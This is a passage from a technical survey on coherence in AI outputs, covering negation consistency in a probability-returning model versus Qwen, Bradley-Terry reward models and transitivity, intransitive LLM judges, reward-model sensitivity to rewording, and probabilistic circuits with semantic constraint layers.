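Some newer systems return probabilities instead of text. One is Jev, a typed-decision model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. It takes a description of a case and a yes/no or multiple-choice question, and returns probabilities for the answers. This removes the need to extract a probability from text, but the answers to different questions may still conflict. Li, He and Li (2026) tested for such conflicts in *Beyond Calibration*, comparing Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model.

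They used 160 items, each with three labels. In 100 items the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60 it was to judge whether medical research passages support a "yes", support a "no" or leave the matter uncertain. Every question stated that exactly one label applies. For each label X, with Y and Z as the other two, the system had to answer three yes/no questions:

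- Is it true that the label is X?
- Is it true that the label is not X?
- Is it true that the label is either Y or Z?

That makes nine questions, and a tenth asked which of the three labels applies. If all ten answers come from one distribution over the labels, they must satisfy several equations, and checking these doesn't require knowing the right label. For Qwen3.8-27B, the main readout was the probability of "yes" as the first token, divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The table gives the average size of the violations.

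| What coherence requires | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, first token |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) + P(not X) = 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| P(X) + P(Y or Z) = 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| P(X) + P(Y) + P(Z) = 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| P(Y or Z) = P(Y) + P(Z) | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| P(Y or Z) = P(not X) | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| P(Y) is no higher than P(not X) or P(Y or Z) | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| Yes/no and multiple-choice answers for X are equal | 0.091 | 0.131 |

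Li and colleagues also asked Qwen to write its probabilities for the plain and negated questions. The sum of these written probabilities differed from one by 0.122 on average, less than half the difference for first-token probabilities but about twice Jev's.

Jev's answers vary by 0.012 on average when someone repeats a question. A coherent system with that much noise would miss a sum of one by about 0.013. Jev misses by 0.064, about five times as much, so random variation doesn't explain most of its incoherence.

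A very confident system could also seem coherent because answers near 0 and 1 leave little room for error. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the 253 of the 480 pairs of plain and negated questions in which the two systems gave the plain question similar probabilities. Jev missed by 0.028 on these and Qwen by 0.257, so the gap was as large as before. Removing the labels "contradiction" and "negative", whose negations are double negatives, widened the gap.

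With the first-token readout, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, and "yes" to both in only 4. For the label "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first), it gave the statement an average probability of 0.11 and its negation 0.42. Its written numbers more often implied "yes" to both (47 pairs) than "no" to both (10 pairs). The same weights produced both patterns, which suggests that much of the incoherence comes from the readout.

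Jev answered "yes" to both in 31 pairs and "no" to both in one. It gave statements about single labels too much probability. Exactly one of three labels applies, so coherent probabilities for those statements must average 1/3, but Jev's averaged 0.380. Its three single-label probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, which allows a sure loss of 0.14.

Jev's violations were larger when its answers were uncertain. They averaged 0.142 when its answer to the plain question was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when the answer was at least 0.4 away. Qwen's first-token violations were about the same size in both groups (0.296 and 0.272). Jev is a closed system, so these figures describe its answers but not the mechanism that makes it more coherent than Qwen.

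The study used only one version of Jev and one language model with its reasoning mode switched off, and other language models may do much better. It also used a single wording for each kind of question. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "Y or Z", which describe the same event, differed by 0.060, about as much as the negation error, so part of that error may be sensitivity to wording in general. A system could also pass every test without reading the case, by always answering 1/3 to the plain questions and the choice options and 2/3 to the others.

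### Which sums the output format fixes

In this experiment, Jev's multiple-choice probabilities are guaranteed to sum to one. Qwen's are too, because the researchers divided the probabilities of the option letters by their total. They did the same with "yes" and "no" within each of Qwen's yes/no questions, so those probabilities also sum to one. Before the division, the first-token probabilities of the allowed answers typically summed to 0.968, so dividing usually changed them little.

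Neither system's output format constrains the sum of probabilities across separate questions, whether for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" or for the three single-label answers. Sending all ten questions to Jev in one request left its negation error unchanged at 0.064.

This suggests asking one multiple-choice question instead of three yes/no questions when the cases are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. If the answer is 0.5 for X, 0.3 for Y and 0.2 for Z, the user can compute 0.5 for "not X" and 0.8 for "X or Y" without asking again. The computed answers satisfy every equation in the table by arithmetic, so their agreement doesn't depend on training.

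The guarantee covers only a single question. Asking again with other options, or with a yes/no question, produces a new set of numbers. Jev's yes/no and multiple-choice answers for the same label differed by 0.091, and dividing the three yes/no answers by their sum raised the difference to 0.096. A user would then have two distributions for the same case that each sum to one but disagree. Li and colleagues advise against mixing probabilities from different question formats in one decision rule. Putting every claim of interest into a single question might avoid the problem, but the list of options would grow as quickly as the table of a joint distribution.

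### Whether a language model owes anyone coherence

Hofweber and colleagues set out the objection that none of this is a fault, because a pre-trained model's task is to match its training text, and that text comes from many people who disagree. Coherent answers could make the model worse at this task. Suppose that in the training data 60% of replies to "Is X true?" are "yes", and so are 55% of replies to "Is X false?", perhaps because different people answer the two questions. A model that learned this text perfectly would give "yes" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55. Perfect learning would therefore preserve this conflict, although it would remove the conflicts between a masked model's predictions.

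The second part of the objection is that such a model may have no credences for the axioms to constrain. Its probabilities describe how a text is likely to continue, which is different from how strongly anyone believes a claim.

Hofweber and colleagues accept the first part of the objection for models trained only to predict ordinary text. But they argue that training for truthfulness gives a model a reason to be coherent, because it makes the model aim at truth. As with the rain forecasts, for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set with a lower squared error, whatever the facts turn out to be. They answer the second part with the definition of credence given earlier. They acknowledge a weakness in their case, which is that human feedback rewards what the raters believe, and that may not be true. In their own experiments, a model's internal probabilities seemed to track how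 incoherent its training data were. They take this as a sign that norms of rationality have some effect, but the result fits the objection at least as well.

The case for coherence in systems like Jev doesn't depend on what a model believes, because their product is probabilities that other programs act on. One program might reject a claim when the probability of "the claim is supported" is below 0.5, and another might reject it when the probability of "the claim is not supported" is above 0.5. The two rules should agree. But if a model answers "no" to both questions, as Qwen's first-token readout did in 196 pairs, the first program rejects the claim and the second accepts it. This harms the organisation running them whether or not the model has beliefs. It doesn't make the model irrational, and a model used only to draft text may not need coherent probabilities. But anyone who uses a model's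 outputs as prices or thresholds needs them to be coherent across all the questions that feed into the decision.

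## Scalar scores and the transitivity they force

A system can contradict itself when each answer comes from a separate computation, as Jev's yes/no answers did. A simple way to prevent this for preferences is to give each option a number and always favour the higher one. Reward models score a language model's responses this way, and developers use the scores to train the language model on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

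### From a response to a score

A reward model usually starts out as a language model that developers have already trained to follow instructions. They replace the layer that scores every token in the vocabulary with a scalar reward head, which outputs one number. The network reads the prompt x followed by the response y and produces a vector h at the last token. The head multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the results:

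r(x, y) = w₁h₁(x, y) + … + wₙhₙ(x, y)

The training data are comparisons, in which someone sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into the probability that A beats B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, and each comparison concerns one prompt, so adding 10 to every score for that prompt would leave the training objective unchanged. A response that scores 4 therefore isn't necessarily better than a response to a different prompt that scores 2.

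### What a single score guarantees

If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. A system that favours the higher score therefore has transitive preferences, whatever its weights are.

Bradley-Terry probabilities also obey a stricter rule, strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, define it for cases in which A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least 1/2. A must then beat C with a probability at least as high as the larger of those two. To prove it, write the difference between A and C as

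r_A − r_C = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C)

Both terms on the right are zero or more because both probabilities are at least 1/2, so their sum is at least as large as either term. The formula gives larger differences higher probabilities.

Solving the formula for the difference gives the log-odds:

ln(P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)) = r_A − r_B

The log-odds are differences between values of a single function, so they sum to zero around every closed loop (the loop condition). Any two of the three pairwise probabilities among A, B and C therefore determine the third. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. Adding log-odds means multiplying odds, so the odds of A beating C are 49 to 9, a probability of 49/58, or about 0.845.

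If people chose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C only 75% of the time, their choices would still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but no Bradley-Terry scores would fit them. A curve that gives 0.7 for a score difference of 1 and 0.75 for a difference of 2 would fit. Transitivity comes from having a single score, while the predicted 0.845 for A over C depends on the Bradley-Terry curve.

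### What a cycle does to the fit

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, and each pair is compared equally often. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair. This is because the likelihood is highest when each response's predicted share of wins matches its actual share. Each response wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, which is half overall, and equal scores also predict half. The likelihood has only one peak, apart from adding a constant to all the scores, so no other scores fit as well. The fitted model therefore captures none of the three clear preferences in the data, and collecting more data of the same kind would not change this.

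### Vectors that can represent cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that gives each response a vector instead of a number. In the simplest version the vector has two entries, (a, b), and the log-odds that response i beats response j are

s(i, j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

For vectors of length 1, this is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from i to j. If A, B and C are at 0°, 120° and 240°, each step around the circle is 120°. The sine of 120° is 0.866, and log-odds of 0.866 correspond to a probability of 0.70. Three vectors can therefore fit the cycle, which was impossible with three scores.

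Swapping i and j changes the sign of s, so P(i beats j) and P(j beats i) sum to one for any weights, but the model's preferences need not be transitive. The model includes Bradley-Terry as a special case, because if every vector is (r, c) with the same c, then s(i, j) = c(rᵢ − rⱼ). With longer vectors, s is a sum of several such terms, and Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2k entries can reproduce any pattern of log-odds among k responses. The network needs to run only once per response, whereas a network that reads two responses together must run once per pair.

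To test the general preference model on cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on several criteria. In one of them, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness and helpfulness beats honesty. The model predicted 100% of comparisons correctly on held-out pairs from each dataset, while Bradley-Terry models got 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. Scores can get at most two of the three comparisons in a strict cycle right, so the three results near 62% are closer to the ceiling of 67% than to chance, though Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley-Terry models' performance to random guessing. The cycles were artificial, so the experiment does not show how often they occur in real preference data.

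The general preference model scored higher than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. At the best of four vector lengths, it averaged 82.29% with a 2-billion-parameter base model and 91.90% with an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 74.85% and 90.56% for Bradley-Terry. The model's ability to represent cycles can't directly explain these gains, because each test item has only one winning and one losing response, and a single pair can't form a cycle.

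Zhang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on each kind of feedback, using two sizes of scoring model and two training methods. After three rounds, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, training on the general preference model's feedback gave the higher win rate in all four comparisons, for example 48.25% against 44.20% for Bradley-Terry. It also produced longer responses (2,582 tokens against 2,151 in that example). After a correction for length, Bradley-Terry had the higher win rate in all four, with 42.21% against 37.74% in the same example. These results therefore don't clearly show that giving up the scalar score improved the trained model.

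### When no reward fits the data

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies the loop condition to comparison data. When every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the probabilities if and only if the log-odds of those probabilities satisfy the condition.

Fitting still produces scores when the condition fails. Xing proves that, for small log-odds, these scores approach the ones that minimize the weighted squared error between score differences and observed log-odds. Each pair is weighted by how often people compared it, so the same human preferences can yield different scores if developers sample the pairs differently.

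The fitted ranking may even contradict the majorities. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, so the majority favors the higher-valued option in every pair. But if people compare each pair equally often, A's shares of wins add up to 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 and B's to 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28. The fitted model has to match these totals, so it scores B above A. In Xing's approximation, with C at zero, A's and B's scores are in the ratio 4 to 5.

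Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention and models the log-odds of a choice as

log-odds = default + attention × difference in value

People might see at once that response B is better than C but miss most of what makes A better than C. A nearly even split in people's preferences can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that the difference between them is hard to notice. Developers can't tell which from comparisons alone, however many they collect. This matters most for subtle faults in fluent responses.

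Xing looked for the effect in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no scores can fit made up 4.2% of their total squared size. In votes simulated from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, this share averaged 2.5% by chance alone and reached 4.2% in only about 1 simulation in 125. This is good evidence against a single score per model, but the misfit is tiny. It adds about 0.0034 bits of log loss per comparison, some of it noise, compared with about 0.12 bits for the cycle of 0.7 preferences. The result also weakened (p = 0.06) when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes came from many people and prompts, and pooling them could create loops without any lapse of attention.

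### Errors and real disagreements

Removing a cycle is an improvement if the cycle was a mistake. Raters get tired and make errors, and a few errors in comparing three nearly equal responses are enough to create a cycle. Those responses should then get roughly equal scores.

A cycle can also come from people who never contradict themselves. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. One person can produce the same cycle by judging on three criteria and choosing whichever response wins on two. A reward model trained on the pooled votes gives all three responses the same score, although no rater considers them equal.

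Chawla and colleagues looked for hidden orderings of this kind in the choices of seven open-weight language models, on two factual tasks and two subjective ones. In nearly all cases, the violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than a single list of scores with random noise could explain. The violations remained when the wording and option order were held fixed. A mixture of several score lists often predicted new choices better than one list did. On moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices took the equivalent of 4.9 lists, compared with 2.6 for human respondents and one for Gemma 4 31B.

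Chawla and colleagues suggest that each list represents a separate system of values. This is less plausible for their task of comparing city populations, which has one correct order. The fit for OLMo 3 7B still used 4.9 lists on that task, so some of the lists may describe systematic confusion. The method was also less reliable on simulated data with five lists than with four or fewer.

Pooled comparisons can't show whether a cycle comes from error or disagreement, since careless raters and principled ones can produce the same percentages. Repeated judgments from each rater can help. If each rater's choices are stable and transitive, the cycle reflects disagreement, and separate scores for different groups would preserve that disagreement. A developer who needs one ranking for everybody must still decide how much weight each group gets. Fitting a single score sets those weights implicitly,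 according to who rated which pairs.

### Scores that change with the wording

The transitivity guarantee applies to texts. Suppose response A scores 2, response B scores 1.5, and a paraphrase of A scores 1. The ranking of the three texts is transitive, but if A and its paraphrase count as the same answer, the model ranks that answer both above and below B.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) measured how much such changes affect reward models. They altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, including paraphrases, typos and added quotation marks. Some changes were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program. Leading reward models consistently lost accuracy. On mathematics problems, swapping the answer formats of the correct and incorrect responses could reduce accuracy from over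 95% to 73%.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. The table compares its accuracy with that of a standard model.

| Test items | Standard, original | Standard, altered | With penalty, original | With penalty, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat, hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
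| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty made the drops smaller in every category, even for kinds of change it had not covered. But it also lowered accuracy on the original items, and the standard model remained better on safety even after the changes. The coherence between wordings here is learned, and it is still far from complete.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) later found similar fragility in vision-language reward models, which score a recorded course of action against a written instruction. It reworded the instruction and left the recording unchanged. Averaging scores over several paraphrases solved only part of the problem and required extra runs of the model. A training penalty on differences between paraphrases substantially improved both robustness and accuracy.

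### What the trained policy inherits

The guarantee also doesn't extend to the policy, the language model that developers train on the scores. Even a perfectly trained policy may write a lower-scoring response more often than a higher-scoring one. Standard training maximises the expected score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The exact solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives A a probability of 0.01 and B 0.20, A scores 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies A's odds against B by e², or about 7.4, but B is still about 2.7 times as likely as A.

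The gap is larger when someone asks the policy which of two responses is better. The policy then answers a new prompt containing both responses, without using the reward model. Nothing in its architecture prevents it from choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, leaves the same gap. It scores each response by β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the starting model's. Because each response gets one number, the resulting order is transitive for any weights. But the score measures how training changed the probability of writing a response, and it doesn't constrain the policy's answer when someone asks it to compare two responses.

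### Judges that compare two responses at once

Developers often use language models as judges this way, asking them to read two responses and name the better one. Several groups have measured how often the verdicts are intransitive. Their studies cover answers to general instructions (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*), sets of four or five answers to chat questions (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025, *TrustJudge*), long-form answers (*LFQA-HP-1M*, 2026), summaries (Gupta and Kumar, 2026, *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*), and school texts and student essays (Brocai and Becker, 2026, *Pair Difficulty Matters*).

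| Source | Judge | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | instructions with intransitive verdicts | 20.9–22.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | instructions with intransitive verdicts | 4.0–8.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | sets with a cycle or conflicting ties | 15.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | cycles of three | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | cycles of three | 12.2% |
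| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | cycles of three | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | four models, including GPT-4o-mini | cycles of three, judging coherence | 0.8–4.1% |
| Brocai and Becker | six small models, including GPT-5.4-mini | cycles of three | 0.0% |
| Brocai and Becker | the same six models | conflicts involving ties | 3.6–29.3% |

The rates come from different tasks and definitions, so they don't show a trend over time. None of these judges is among the strongest models of 2026. A judge choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Even low rates can affect many rankings. Gupta and Kumar's judges compared eight summaries of each document, which makes 56 triples per document, and between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and criterion. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the overall win rates of 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, probably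 because transitive verdicts greatly outnumbered intransitive ones.

Whether a judge's preferences appear transitive also depends on how a study treats ties. Brocai and Becker presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge changed its verdict. The typical conflict was a tie between A and B, a tie between B and C, and a preference between A and C. A judge with scalar scores could produce the same pattern if it declared a tie whenever two scores were close. For example, if A, B and C score 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and any gap below 1 is a tie, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. A scalar score therefore guarantees transitive ties only if a tie means exactly equal scores.

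Brocai and Becker argue that intransitivity is a weak indicator of a judge's quality because it occurs mostly between texts that are nearly equal. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, intransitivity had a correlation of −0.61 with how well the judge's ranking matched the human one, which is not statistically significant with so few points. How often the judge gave the same verdict when the order of the two texts was swapped was a much better predictor for pairs with very different human ratings, with a correlation of 0.90.

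A judge can also be transitive but unstable. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, describe a judge that shuffles the options at random and answers every comparison according to that order. It never produces a cycle, but its ranking changes on every run. They tested three language models on prioritizing homeless people for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama's verdicts had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most consistent across runs.

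Developers can guarantee a transitive order by having a judge rate each response separately and then comparing the ratings, but this order may conflict with the judge's direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues found such conflicts in 23.32% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, partly because a five-point scale can give the same rating to responses of different quality. Averaging over the judge's probabilities on a finer scale reduced the conflicts to 14.89%. For direct comparisons, they used the judge's probabilities to break ties, which lowered intransitivity from 15.22% to 4.40%. Some intransitivity remained because the judge still evaluates each pair separately.

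## Explicit probabilistic models and constraint layers

Some networks explicitly compute a joint distribution and take all their answers from it. This makes their probabilities coherent, just as ranking options by a scalar score makes preferences coherent. A table listing the probability of every combination of values is usually too large to store, so a probabilistic circuit represents the distribution as a network of sums and products instead.

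### A small circuit

Suppose a network tags photographs, and its two tags are A, "contains a cat", and B, "contains an animal". The circuit mixes two simple distributions with weights 0.3 and 0.7, and within each of them the tags are independent. The first gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.8. The second gives them 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of both tags together is

P(A and B) = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.23

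The same calculation gives 0.18 for A without B, 0.08 for B without A, and 0.51 for neither. The four probabilities sum to one.

A question about one tag doesn't require all four cells. B is either present or absent, so its two probabilities sum to 1 within each distribution, and we can replace the factors for B with 1:

P(A) = 0.3 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.41

Likewise, P(B) = 0.31, so P(A or B) = 0.41 + 0.31 − 0.23 = 0.49. The probability of an animal given a cat is 0.23/0.41, or about 0.56. These answers can't conflict, because the circuit gives the same results as the full table would.

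A neural network can supply the circuit's parameters for each photograph, using a softmax for the mixture weights and a function with outputs between 0 and 1 for the tag probabilities. If the network's weights were random, the tag predictions would be worthless, but their probabilities would still be coherent. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) uses this design to predict several bytes of text at once, with circuits whose probabilities sum to one whatever the network has learned. A mixture of two products can exactly represent a two-byte text that is always yy or nn, which independent predictions for each byte can't.

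A mixture of 100 products over thirty yes-or-no variables needs 3,099 numbers, while the full probability table needs more than a billion, but such a mixture can represent only some of the possible tables. Deeper circuits, which alternate layers of sums and products, can represent more.

### The conditions that make questions cheap

Replacing factors with 1 doesn't work in every network of sums and products. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) points out that circuits without structural conditions are intractable, and even their total probability is hard to compute.

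The most important condition is decomposability, which requires the factors in each product to depend on different variables. Suppose a circuit multiplied two factors that both depended on A. The first is 0.9 if there is a cat and 0.1 if not, and the second is 0.2 if there is a cat and 0.8 if not. The true total is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, but replacing each factor with its own sum, which is 1, gives a total of 1.

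Smoothness requires all parts of a sum to cover the same variables. If the first distribution in the example mentioned only A, its weight of 0.3 would count once for photographs with an animal and again for those without. The true total would be 1.3, but the shortcut would still give 1. Adding the missing variable is an easy fix. *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) notes that any circuit can be made smooth with only a polynomial increase in size, and the 2026 tutorial calls smoothness "a bit of a cosmetic property".

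If a circuit is both smooth and decomposable, one pass through it gives the probability of any partial assignment, such as "cat, whatever the other tags". A conditional probability takes two passes and a division.

Finding the single most probable combination of values is harder. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024) notes that it requires determinism as well as smoothness and decomposability. Determinism means that at most one part of each sum is non-zero for any complete assignment, so one can find the best combination by replacing each sum with a maximum. Without determinism, this method can fail. Suppose a mixture has weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first part always produces outcome X, and the other two always produce Y. Taking the maximum selects X, although Y has a probability of 0.6.

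### Adding a rule

The photograph model gives "cat" a probability of 0.41 and "animal" only 0.31. These probabilities would be coherent if the tags were unrelated, but every cat is an animal. Suppose a bettor uses them as prices for tickets that pay 1 if the tag is correct. An opponent can sell the bettor a "cat" ticket for 0.41 and buy an "animal" ticket from the bettor for 0.31, which leaves the bettor down 0.10. If there is a cat, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel out. If there isn't, the bettor gets nothing back, so the bettor always loses at least 0.10.

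To impose the rule, we remove the forbidden cell, "cat but no animal", and rescale the rest. The forbidden cell has a probability of 0.18, so we divide the other three by 0.82:

- P(A and B) = 0.23/0.82 = 0.280
- P(B without A) = 0.08/0.82 = 0.098
- P(neither) = 0.51/0.82 = 0.622

Now P(A) = 0.280 and P(B) = 0.378. The opponent's trade no longer works, because "animal" is more probable than "cat".

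Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, turned this calculation into an output layer for neural networks. For an input x and a combination of labels y, the layer computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the circuit's distribution before the rule applies, c is 1 if the labels obey the rule and 0 if they don't, and Z is the total probability of the permitted combinations under q, which is 0.82 in the example. Any combination that breaks the rule has a probability of exactly zero, whatever the network's weights are.

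With many labels, there are too many combinations to go through one by one, so the layer also turns the rule into a circuit. "A implies B" becomes a sum of two mutually exclusive branches, "A and B" and "not A". These branches have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.1 in the first distribution, and 0.02 and 0.8 in the second. Both pairs happen to total 0.82, so the weighted average is also 0.82.

The two circuits must split their variables in compatible ways. Multiplying and rescaling them then takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) notes that circuits which all split their variables the same way can be less compact. A mixture of independent distributions, like the one in the example, avoids the problem because it is compatible with any smooth and decomposable rule circuit.

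Another version of the layer uses only the rule's circuit, and the network sets the weights on the circuit's branches. For "cat implies animal", the network would output one probability for the branch "cat and animal" and another for "animal" given that there is no cat. Those two numbers can describe every distribution that obeys the rule.

### Semantic loss, the trained counterpart

A developer can instead leave the output layer unchanged and penalize the network for breaking the rule. Semantic loss does this with the same quantity that the layer divides by. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, define this loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs, treated as independent, satisfy the rule. If a network gives A 0.41 and B 0.31, it breaks the rule with probability 0.41 × 0.69 = 0.283, so the loss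 is −ln 0.717, or about 0.33. Training adds a multiple of this to the ordinary loss.

The penalty falls as the network gets closer to obeying the rule. With independent outputs, the probability of a violation is P(A) × (1 − P(B)), which is zero only if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0 or "animal" a probability of 1. Independent outputs therefore can't represent the distribution with P(A) = 0.280 and P(B) = 0.378, which obeys the rule while leaving both labels uncertain.

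A network can also reduce the penalty by avoiding situations where the rule applies. In their 2024 chapter, Ahmed and colleagues used semantic loss to train a generator of Super Mario Bros. levels, with rules about which tiles must appear together in a pipe. When the penalty was large, pipes could vanish from the levels, because a level without pipes cannot break these rules. Introducing the penalty later and increasing it gradually solved this. The share of valid levels then almost doubled, and the generator kept about 82% of the pipe tiles.

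### What happens on the same tasks

The 2022 paper compared the two approaches on three tasks. In the first, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with a third of its edges missing. In the second, it received a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and had to predict that person's ranking of four others. In the third, it had to find the easiest route across a 12 × 12 terrain map from the game Warcraft II. A prediction is valid if it obeys the rules of the task, and correct if it matches the recorded answer in full. A variant of semantic loss also rewards confidence in one of the valid outputs.

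| Task | Result | Plain network | Semantic loss | Loss with confidence term | Probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | valid | 7.0% | 75.2% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Grid paths | correct | 5.6% | 28.5% | 30.1% | 37.6% |
| Sushi rankings | valid | 2.7% | 69.8% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Sushi rankings | correct | 1.0% | 15.0% | 18.2% | 20.8% |
| Warcraft routes | valid | 56.9% | 61.2% | not reported | 100% |
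| Warcraft routes | correct | 55.0% | 59.4% | not reported | 78.2% |

The 2024 chapter reports different validity figures for semantic loss, 69.9% on grid paths and 67.4% on Warcraft, but the methods rank in the same order.

The sushi task is closely related to transitive preferences. The outputs are yes-or-no answers to questions like "Is this item in second place?", and only 24 of the 65,536 possible patterns for four items describe a ranking. The plain network almost never produced one of those 24, while the layer always does. Unlike a list of scores, the layer also gives a probability to each ranking, so it can represent people who disagree, such as the three raters behind Condorcet's cycle, without producing an intransitive prediction.

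A network can get most of the parts right and still produce an incoherent whole. On the Warcraft maps, the plain network labelled 97.7% of squares correctly, but the few errors broke many of its routes. The network with the constraint layer labelled slightly fewer squares correctly (96.3%) but got many more complete routes right.

The layer may be more accurate because it enforces the rule or because it can represent dependence between labels. Ahmed and colleagues also compared it with an older layer that guarantees consistency with a hierarchy of classes, such as cats within animals. Both layers were perfectly consistent on twelve datasets, so the guarantee can't explain the difference in their accuracy. The probabilistic layer predicted the full set of labels correctly significantly more often on eleven of the datasets. On images of microalgae, it did so 58.7% of the time, compared with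 48.2% for the older layer.

In a later comparison, *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026) took rules from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they can be related. For example, an artist can influence another artist, but a record label can't. They generated four artificial datasets from an ontology with ten kinds of thing and five relations. Networks trained with semantic loss obeyed the rules in at least 97.8% of cases but were no more accurate than the plain network, labelling between 6% and 31% of examples completely correctly. The probabilistic layer always obeyed the rules and labelled between 22% and 50% of examples completely correctly. DeepProbLog, a system based on logic programming, obeyed the rules at least 99.8% of the time but labelled only 2% to 5%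 of examples completely correctly.

The plain network's reported consistency, between 0.7% and 30.7%, is hard to interpret. On two datasets it is lower than the share of completely correct answers, which should be impossible if the correct answers follow the ontology's rules. The results are clearer for a second task, in which the network was given each item's type and only had to predict the relations. The plain network's predictions followed the rules in 69% to 89% of cases, and semantic loss made almost no difference. The layer again produced no violations. It was more accurate on three datasets and about as accurate on the fourth (46.2% completely correct, against 46.9%).

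### The cost of the layer

Both methods usually begin by compiling the rule into a circuit, which may be the most computationally demanding step. In the worst case the circuit is exponentially large, and the 2022 paper gives a size of 10¹⁰ for the rule about Warcraft routes. Lazzari and colleagues name compilation as the main limit on their approach. Semantic loss needs the circuit only during training, while the probabilistic layer also needs it for every prediction.

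*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) tested how far several methods scale, with a limit of five seconds per training example. The probabilistic layer learned to add two handwritten digits but timed out with sixteen. It also timed out on the 12 × 12 Warcraft maps, where the 2022 version had succeeded with a different encoding of the rule.

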